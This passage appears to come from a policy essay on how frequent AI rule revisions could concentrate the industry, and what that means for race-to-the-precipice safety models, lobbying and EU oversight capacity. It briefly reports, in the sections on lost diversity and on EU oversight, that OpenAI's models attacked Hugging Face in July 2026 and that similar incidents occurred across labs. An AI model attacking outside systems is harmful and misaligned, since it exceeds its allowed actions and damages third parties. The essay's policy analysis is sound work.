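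Ng prefers rules for applications to rules for models. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI, suggests regulating products with known risks, such as insurance underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles. That would spare model developers, including small and open-source ones, but the firms that make the products, such as the fifteen-person seller of hiring software, would pay for every revision. Mowshowitz objects to this approach because checking how people use a general-purpose model would require far more intrusive monitoring than checking who trains one.

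### Making revisions rarer or cheaper

Lawmakers who keep adaptive rules can reduce the burden by lowering n, the number of changes a year, or A, the cost of each change.

| Measure | Effect on n | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Stable core with revisable annexes | Lower for the core, perhaps higher for annexes | Lower if each annex affects only a few documents |
| Fixed revision calendar | Lower | Higher per revision, but lower in total |
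| Longer notice | None | Lower |
| Recognition of earlier work | None | Lower for firms that already comply |
| Machine-readable rules | None, or higher if officials revise more readily | Lower |
| Sandboxes | None | Lower for participants |
| Tiering | Near zero for exempt firms | Lower for firms with lighter duties |

Schrepel proposes that each law state which of its parts are essential. Only legislators could change those, while officials could update the rest more quickly. The AI Act already works roughly like this, since the Commission can amend its annexes but not its definition of an AI system. A change to an annex is minor for most firms, but a firm whose product the Commission adds to the high-risk list takes on all the high-risk duties at once.

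A fixed calendar saves money by bundling changes. Suppose the small seller of hiring software pays €20,000 for each of three amendments a year, including a fixed €8,000 for engaging a lawyer, briefing staff and reissuing documents. A single yearly package would cost it €44,000 instead of €60,000, because it would pay the fixed cost only once. Schrepel suggests reviewing technical annexes every year, operational provisions every three years and the core every five. At each review, officials would have to propose changes or explain why none were necessary.

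Schrepel would also add unscheduled triggers, so reviews would no longer happen only on scheduled dates. Member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population could ask for a review, and indicators such as market concentration could start one automatically. Another trigger would ease the burden on small firms once their compliance costs passed a set share of revenue. This is the most direct answer to the argument about concentration, but regulators would have to collect cost data that they mostly lack, and the data would omit companies that never opened. Schrepel suggests surveying founders and investors about projects they abandoned, though he concedes that this evidence will always be incomplete.

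Longer notice lets a small firm spread the work over several months, but only if the firm uses the time, and most websites did not do so before the GDPR took effect. It also gives legislators time to change their minds, which disadvantages firms that prepared early, as happened with the EU's August 2026 deadline.

Regulators can also accept documents and test results from the old version of a rule until a product changes substantially. This helps small incumbents but may widen the gap between incumbents and entrants. In the five-year example with one change a year, the incumbent paid $2 million and the entrant $2.6 million. If recognition halves the cost of each change, they pay $1 million and $1.8 million. The entrant saves $800,000, but the incumbent saves $1 million, so the entrant's disadvantage grows from $600,000 to $800,000. The entrant still pays the full cost of learning the rules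 from scratch. Any measure that lowers the cost of adapting but not the cost of learning has this effect.

If officials published rules in machine-readable form, vendors could update their compliance tools on the day of a change. Machine-readable reporting is a separate idea, in which firms send regulators structured data. Schrepel wants structured reports and public logs of every revision with the reasons for it. He would also require suppliers of high-risk systems to give national authorities a live data connection. A fifteen-person company would bear this as a fixed cost, and the money would be wasted if the authorities could not process the data.

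In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed requirements. A participant can ask what a revised rule means before spending money to comply. Vinals Musquera and Brennen recommend sandboxes for testing rules before full implementation, but not as a substitute for stable legislation. A sandbox with twenty places would have little effect on market structure unless the regulator published its answers for other firms.

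Administrative help for small firms may achieve more. In *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a staff paper from Australia's Industry Commission, Bickerdyke and Lattimore (1997) recommend contact services for these firms, a single office that handles all the rules on an activity, and information on how to avoid breaches. They consider such help the clearest case for treating small firms differently, because it lowers costs without weakening the rule.

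### When exemptions pay

Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) makes the economic case for tiering regulation by firm size. Part of the cost of regulating a firm is fixed, while the benefit to society usually grows roughly in proportion to the firm's size. Below some size, the cost exceeds the benefit, and society gains by exempting the firm.

Frequent revision raises the revenue at which the benefit of regulating a firm covers the cost. Suppose regulation yields 8 cents of benefit per dollar of a firm's revenue, after subtracting costs that grow with revenue. With a standing cost of $300,000 a year and a $400,000 revision every four years, the fixed cost averages $400,000 a year and the break-even revenue is $5 million. With a revision every year, the fixed cost is $700,000 and the break-even revenue is $8.75 million. A government that plans frequent revisions therefore has reason to exempt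 firms up to a larger size, unless the revisions also make the rule more beneficial.

Bradford's model supports exemptions under every assumption it tests, but practical costs make the case for them unclear. Officials have to define and check firm size, and each firm has to find out whether it qualifies. These costs recur when lawmakers change the threshold, as the EU did in July 2026 when it extended its relief to larger firms. Small firms can also buy compliance services from outside specialists, as Bradford notes, and the case for an exemption weakens as those services become cheaper.

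Bickerdyke and Lattimore are more sceptical. They find tiering most likely to be worthwhile where the cost gap lets a few large firms dominate a market and use their market power, or where large firms do not offer close substitutes for what small firms sell, as in hairdressing. In the evidence they reviewed, the average Australian small firm's disadvantage was around 1 per cent of turnover, which they thought unlikely to change its competitive position much. In surveys, medium to large firms, though not the largest, were most concerned about regulation. Trebbi and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with compliance taking the largest share of payroll at firms with about 500 employees.

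Unlike in hairdressing, large companies sell close substitutes for small sellers' hiring software, so the case for exempting small sellers depends on the risk of market domination. The forecast first-year compliance cost of 7 to 10 per cent of revenue is far above the Australian average, but most of it is the cost of starting to comply. An exemption would therefore mainly help new sellers, and only part of its value would come from sparing them rule revisions.

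An exemption can also discourage growth. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below that threshold. The economists estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above it. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4 per cent of GDP when wages could not adjust fully and 1.3 per cent when they could. Small firms gained, and workers lost most. A similar threshold could protect the smallest firms in a market while reducing the number that grow large enough to challenge the leaders.

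AI developers could respond to compute thresholds in the same way. Techdirt's *SB 1047*, an opinion article, predicted that companies would train smaller models to stay outside the California bill. The incentive depends on how much a developer's duties increase at the threshold. During drafting of the later California law, now in force, an Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups, and the final version raised it to $500 million. A start-up with less revenue than that has less reason to keep its models under the compute threshold, because crossing it brings only the basic duties.

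## Concentration, competition between AI labs and safety

Exemptions can fail, and lawmakers may not grant them, so frequent rule changes could leave fewer AI developers. The argument's last premise is that this would matter, partly for safety, meaning avoiding serious accidents and misuse. Many people who worry about AI risk assume that fewer developers would be an improvement, because each would feel less pressure to hurry. If they are right, frequent rule changes would make AI safer by reducing the number of developers.

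### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express this intuition as a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

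Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when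 the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e).

The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 4, meaning the largest possible advantage in skill is four times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and e = 0.5, meaning a team values a rival's success half as much as its own.

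| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

The risk is higher with ten teams than with two, whatever the teams know. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team to two lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one. With many more teams, each expects stiffer competition and the risk rises again. When skill matters less, adding a third team no longer lowers the risk. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 to 67 per cent with two teams and about 90 per cent with ten.

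Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.2. Winning this way is worth about 0.2 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. A lead of 0.5 or more would allow complete safety.

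Today's frontier developers publish test scores and sell access to their models, so they know a lot about each other. If full knowledge is the closest case, the effect of churn depends on which firms it removes. The risk in the last column falls with fewer teams because the top two are then usually further apart. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), or 1.33 with two teams and 0.36 with ten. But rule changes do not remove firms at random. If churn drove out the eight weakest of ten developers, the gap between the leader and the runner-up would stay the same, and so would the risk. For the risk to fall, the runner-up would have to leave or merge with the leader. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but repeated amendments to a compliance rule are unlikely to cause mergers at the frontier.

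### Enmity, shared disaster and careless laggards

The risk depends on more than the number of teams. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the number of teams enters the risk formula only multiplied by their enmity, so two teams with enmity 1 run the same risk as ten with enmity 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity constant as the number of teams changes, but enmity could rise as teams drop out. The last two teams might each lose more from the other's victory, especially if governments treat them as national champions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such a race between the United States and China. Such a race would probably leave less time for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. It would also make cooperation on safety research harder and encourage secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues see a trade-off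 in secrecy, since rivals who know less about each other take fewer risks but find it harder to build trust.

Enmity between AI companies could also fall if they promised to give away part of any extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model to study such a promise. A company that expects to share in a rival's winnings has less reason to cut corners on safety, however many rivals it has.

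The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and that only the winner can cause one. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls on the company that skipped the precautions. If that company has a disaster, its rivals carry on, so a market with several developers, unlike a market with one, still has replacements.

If companies behind the leader can also cause disasters, the number of weak developers matters again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies. In each of at least five rounds, players chose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. As the title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Driving out struggling companies might then remove some of the most careless ones,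 but each costly rule change could first push them further behind and tempt them to take more risks.

A second experiment, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), used language models as the players. In groups of three to five, how a model reacted to its position in the race showed no consistent relationship with group size. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and a language model in a short game is a poor substitute for a company's board.

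Fewer developers also means fewer separate judgments about what is safe, a factor the race model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about this. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten. This is probably a better argument for a small field than the race model, because it doesn't depend on who is in the lead. But it applies only to developers able to build the dangerous system, and few of the firms that regulatory churn threatens could do so.

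### Secure profits and the lesson from banking

A company with secure profits has more to lose from a disaster, and it can pay for precautions without falling behind its competitors. Economists have debated the same idea in banking since the 1980s, with far more data than anyone has on AI.

A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable if the bank expects good future profits. Suppose a bank can earn 5 this year by lending prudently. Risky lending would earn 20 half the time, and the rest of the time the bank would fail and the deposit insurer would repay its customers. Risky lending earns the owners 10 on average, so they prefer it unless failure also costs them a valuable charter. If the charter is worth 15, the even chance of losing it reduces the value of risky lending to 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and the bank lends prudently. If new competitors reduce the charter's value to 6, risky lending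 is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the bank chooses it.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why American banks ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after decades of apparent calm under deposit insurance. Competition had eroded their charter values, and they responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. In data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, which Keeley (1988) describes in a working-paper version, banks whose charters had lost value took more risk.

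Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the wider evidence "mixed" and showed that theory could easily predict the opposite, with banks' loans becoming riskier as the market becomes more concentrated. A bank with little competition can charge borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default and leads some to take bigger gambles to cover the cost. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, developed a model that predicts fewer bank failures where competition is stronger, and found support for it among about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries.

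Later economists combined the two effects. Higher interest rates cause more defaults, but they also bring in more money from the borrowers who repay, which cushions the bank against losses. When a market has very few banks, an additional competitor lowers the risk of failure, mainly because borrowers pay lower rates. Once there are many banks, another one raises the risk, because margins become too thin to absorb losses. Frontier AI already has few developers, so the parallel gives little reason to expect that losing more would make AI safer.

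The parallel with banking is loose, but both arguments have a counterpart in AI. Frontier developers resemble Keeley's banks in that the damage from a disaster could far exceed the company's worth, leaving other people to bear the rest. They might also resemble Boyd and de Nicoló's lenders, since a dominant developer could charge more to the firms that build on its model, which would then have less to spend on testing their products. Nobody has measured either effect in AI. Banks fail often enough for economists to count the failures, but the AI disasters that worry people most have not happened.

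Banking research also distinguishes between taking risks and being likely to fail. A bank with high margins can lend carelessly and survive the losses. Similarly, a rich AI company might survive an accident that badly hurt its users, so its financial security doesn't guarantee their safety.

### What a smaller field would lose

Developers who work separately can try different methods of making models safe, and a method that fails at one company may succeed at another. The benefit depends on how different the methods are. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the leading companies train their models in much the same way, three of them may provide little more variety than one. Losing a smaller developer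 with an unusual approach could then matter more than its market share suggests.

Rivals also watch each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that skips precautions may be found out and lose all its customers. If skipping precautions doubles a company's speed, a careless company competing with a careful one gets two thirds of the market unless someone exposes it, compared with half if both are careful. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, a company gains by being careless against a careful rival only if the chance of exposure is below a quarter.

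The chance of exposure could easily fall in an industry with fewer companies. Fewer researchers at rival labs would be able to test a company's claims, and employees who wanted to report a problem would have fewer places to work afterwards. Exposure also matters less if customers have nowhere else to go. But a handful of companies may attract more attention from journalists and governments than fifty would.

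The remaining objection to concentration is about power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would soon give humanity "almost unimaginable power". If so, it matters how many people control it. The managers of a single dominant developer could decide which companies, and even which governments, get the best models. A government that wanted to misuse AI would need to pressure only one company, and competing developers could not offer the public an alternative.

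The race model leaves out any harm from concentrated power. It has two final outcomes, a safe AI and a disaster, and its measure of risk treats a safe AI as equally good whoever owns it. Anyone who uses the model to argue for fewer developers is assuming that concentrated power is harmless. A person can accept every formula in the model and still prefer a slightly riskier race among five developers to a safer monopoly.

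### Restraint among the leading developers in 2026

The frontier is already concentrated because of costs that have little to do with compliance, so the behaviour of the few leading developers is some evidence of how concentration affects safety. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January, though no incident had prompted this. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

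Anthropic's delay fits the race model, in which a leader can be expected to give up part of a short lead to improve safety. It also fits the argument about money, since ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. That money came from investors, though, not from profits protected by a lack of competition. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have punished its caution.

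The delay set back AI progress by much less time than it lasted. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. However, postponing capabilities was not the main purpose, and six more weeks of work on security could be worth more than the estimate suggests.

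Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland predicts that this would have more effect than the training delay if the company kept the promise throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research. The wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

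*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months. During the wait, researchers would go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by these estimates the proposed waiting periods would delay superintelligence by far less than that.

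Some readers doubted that the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the deception. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real, which is why Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in a discussion of earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The same objection applies to this pause, and Anthropic has accepted part of it by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company.

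OpenAI slowed down for a different reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by speeding up, whatever the others do. A small group can escape this dilemma more easily than a large one, because its members can watch each other and retaliate against any that cheat. So far, having few leading companies has not ended the race. An outside evaluator estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

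Amodei writes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is presumably part of the reason, since an open agreement among the leading firms to delay their products can look like a cartel. In a more concentrated market, such an agreement is easier to make but also looks more suspicious.

AI labs cooperate more easily when they give up little by doing so. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses their researchers had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They also brought forward their own switch to safer encryption to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security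 to 2027*, calls such a joint statement rare.

The statement shows that two fierce competitors can coordinate on what to disclose, at least when a government is closely involved. Neither company had to give up a product or a lead, and neither promised to stop testing its models' ability to break codes. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American labs "are not the only research labs". The companies found the weaknesses separately, which also illustrates a benefit of having more than one developer. A company has less reason to keep such a discovery to itself if a rival may soon make the same one.

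Foreign rivals limit what a few American companies can achieve by agreeing among themselves. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. If regulatory churn reduced the number of American developers from six to three, they might reach a deal more easily, but the race with China would be much the same.

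Amodei (2026) relies on competition as well as agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff. New employees tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. This works only if skilled people have several employers to choose from, so concentration would weaken it.

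Amodei admits a tension in the approach, which works best for the leading company even though being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even its own safety standards are inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, losing this form of competition would matter less.

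### Firms that build on other companies' models

Most firms threatened by frequent rule changes are not racing to build frontier models. The fifteen-person seller of hiring software does not train such models, so its closure would not change n, the number of competitors in the race model. The closure would affect the safety of hiring software, where the main danger is that many users come to depend on the same flawed product.

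Suppose 100 employers use ten hiring tools, ten employers to each, and each tool has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, such as rejecting qualified older applicants. If the flaws are independent, five employers are affected on average. If all 100 employers instead use one tool with the same chance of a flaw, the average is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 are affected at once. An older applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects could normally apply to another, but if every employer used the same flawed tool, they would all reject that applicant.

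Concentration also has an advantage, because a single supplier can correct a flaw for all 100 employers with one update and may be able to afford better tests. With ten tools, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 40 per cent, and each small supplier has to find its own mistakes. But flaws are easier to notice when tools can be compared. If nine tools accept an applicant and the tenth refuses, someone has a reason to investigate.

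A market can also have many sellers but few underlying models. Ten hiring tools built on the same frontier model may share its flaws, while three tools built on different models might not. If churn closed seven of ten sellers but the remaining three used different models, employers might be no more exposed to a common flaw than before. They would be more exposed if rule changes pushed the surviving sellers towards the one model supplier with the most complete compliance documents.

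## Concentration and the capacity to oversee AI companies

Concentration appeals to regulators because an authority with fewer companies to watch can watch each more closely. But its oversight capacity (its ability to understand, inspect and sanction those companies) also depends on what they know and supply, and a concentrated market gives it fewer alternative sources of both.

### Fewer firms to inspect

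The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people. About a dozen developers are above the EU's compute threshold, so the unit has about three officials for each. If half the developers left the market, it would have about six. Large companies also have compliance departments that keep orderly records and deal with the same officials year after year, whereas a fifteen-person company may have nobody free to respond to regulators.

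The gain at the frontier is smaller than this suggests, because much of the work depends on the number of models. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 is right, each of the 36 officials would have roughly three to eight models above the threshold. If two developers merge and go on releasing as many models as before, the regulator avoids some introductory meetings but still has to do nearly all the same testing.

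Having fewer sellers would help oversight more for ordinary AI products. Suppose a national authority can inspect 20 sellers of hiring software a year. It would reach each one every ten years if there were 200, and every two years if there were 40. But inspectors also learn by comparing firms. If one seller claims that nobody can test for age discrimination at a reasonable price, an authority overseeing 40 sellers can probably find one that does.

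### What regulators need from the firms they supervise

Regulators who lack expertise tend to rely on outsiders for it. The R Street Institute argues that lawmakers under pressure to act on AI turn to the companies they want to regulate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told Politico that the Trump administration had hired no experts before it began restricting models in June 2026.

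The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, about three times as many as the EU's evaluation unit has now. But the institute tests models by agreement with their developers, because no law lets it demand access. The EU's AI Office can demand access. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the office can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

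Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, only three weeks after its new powers took effect. The companies still assemble the answers themselves, however, and officials need to know a good deal about a model to notice what an answer omits.

The office can get some information without it passing through the developer's lawyers. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) describes three channels the Commission has opened: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Concentration would probably weaken the second, since companies have more to lose by annoying their supplier when there are few others to buy from.

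The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July showed how much the EU relies on what a company chooses to tell it. LawAI says that OpenAI informed the AI Office. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notice came late or the office did not pass it on.

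Dependence extends to infrastructure and people. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that a few large companies supply much of the computing power and expertise on which AI deployment depends, and so become "co-stewards" of the rules. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and a regulator that hires only people without such ties will have a short list. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) records a complaint from four civil society groups, who allege a conflict of interest in the appointment of the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions.)

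Sanctions are harder to use against a supplier that many people need. If ten developers have equal shares of the market and the AI Office orders one to withdraw its model, a tenth of users have to switch. With three developers, a third of users have to switch, and the public authorities among them may ask the office to reconsider.

Governments can still oversee AI companies, as the White House showed with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. It partly retreated on Anthropic two weeks later, which could be a sign that it depends on the company or that officials were correcting an overreaction. The timing alone is not enough to tell which.

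### Why each revision matters

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. Firms can influence a fixed rule while legislators write it, but afterwards only through enforcement and the courts. An adaptive rule gives them another chance to influence it at every review.

Attending those reviews, much like compliance, costs small companies more relative to their size. A large developer has permanent policy staff, so one more consultation costs it little. The fifteen-person seller of hiring software would have to send a founder, for a small chance of changing a sentence. It will usually leave the job to a trade association, whose larger members may want something else. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by the campaigning research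 group SOMO.

In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had reopened laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration in response to outside lobbying. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission's decisions fell short of the standards for evidence and transparency. The finding concerns how the Commission revised the laws, so it supports better procedures at least as much as fewer revisions.

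In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game played in steps. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government decides whether to pursue the evaders or tolerate them, and finally companies can leave the market. In the global version, companies also play governments against each other, since each country wants investment and few want to be the only strict regulator.

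The model explains why the same threat helps some firms more than others. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Governments notice such decisions, but a small seller of hiring software would not sway them by leaving. Lancieri and colleagues do not model repeated revision, but each new round would presumably let companies repeat the threat, which would carry more weight in a market with fewer suppliers.

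Developers can be expected to comply when evasion costs more than complying. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in revenue would have to spend €30 million to comply. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue is €300 million, so the developer would expect to save money by evading the rule if it puts the chance of that fine below 10 per cent. Evasion is more attractive when the regulator has few staff or its staff are busy learning a revised rule.

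Their examples of capture include smaller companies. They say technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, but they also think Mistral, a French start-up far smaller than Google, partly succeeded in shaping EU policy on AI. Mistral's advantage was presumably that European governments wanted a European developer.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, a term from a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Suppose a new duty adds €1 per customer to a large seller's costs and €8 per customer to its small rivals' costs. If the small sellers raise their prices by €5 to recover part of the cost, the large seller can raise its price by almost as much without losing customers, and earn nearly €4 more from each. It can profit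 even if it pays more in total to comply than all its rivals together.

A one-off adjustment cost helps the large seller less directly. A firm pays it once, however many customers it has, so it gives small sellers no immediate reason to raise prices. The large seller benefits only when some rivals close or stay out of the market.

A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be expected to ask for strict rules or frequent new ones, while one lobbying only to save itself money would ask for lax rules, late rules or none. The drafting of the EU's code of practice and technical standards provides some evidence of what kind of rules large companies ask for.

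### Who drafted the code of practice

Independent experts chaired the drafting of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that some participants had much more access than others.

The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, academics and smaller companies, could not attend. In the general meetings they could not unmute themselves, and they submitted questions through a website where participants voted for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission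 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers, which was true by headcount.

The report's strongest evidence is how the text of the Code changed. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. A duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, add that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

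The companies' requests may not have caused the changes that followed them. The US government had also written to the Commission opposing the code, and the Commission had by then made competitiveness a priority. Both campaign groups oppose corporate influence in general, and many of their sources are anonymous. Even if their account is right, the companies wanted weaker duties, which would lower costs for Mistral as well as Google. This is poor evidence that the companies were trying to raise rivals' costs.

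Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports a complaint about Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, the consultants who helped the AI Office with drafting the code. Wavestone and CEPS had also worked on the 2021 study behind the 17 per cent and €400,000 figures. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, a company that sells services for several model developers had bought Intellera, and CEPS counted the largest American technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But a regulator with enough staff to sort and summarise comments itself would not have had to consider whether its consultants had one.

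### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI standards does not publish its membership. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
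| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not given | 29 | 20% |

The group gets its headline figure of 55 per cent by counting consultants with industry. The European Commission, replying to an Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026, cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because some consultants may have described themselves as independent, and counting them that way could give the campaigners' data a majority from outside industry too. Both counts rely on what people say about themselves, and neither is complete, since the Commission puts the membership at more than 200.

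Headcounts also don't show how the committee reaches decisions. National standards bodies hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to share a line manager. Another participant said that about twenty people on a national committee follow the work and at most five do the writing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had earlier found that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part.

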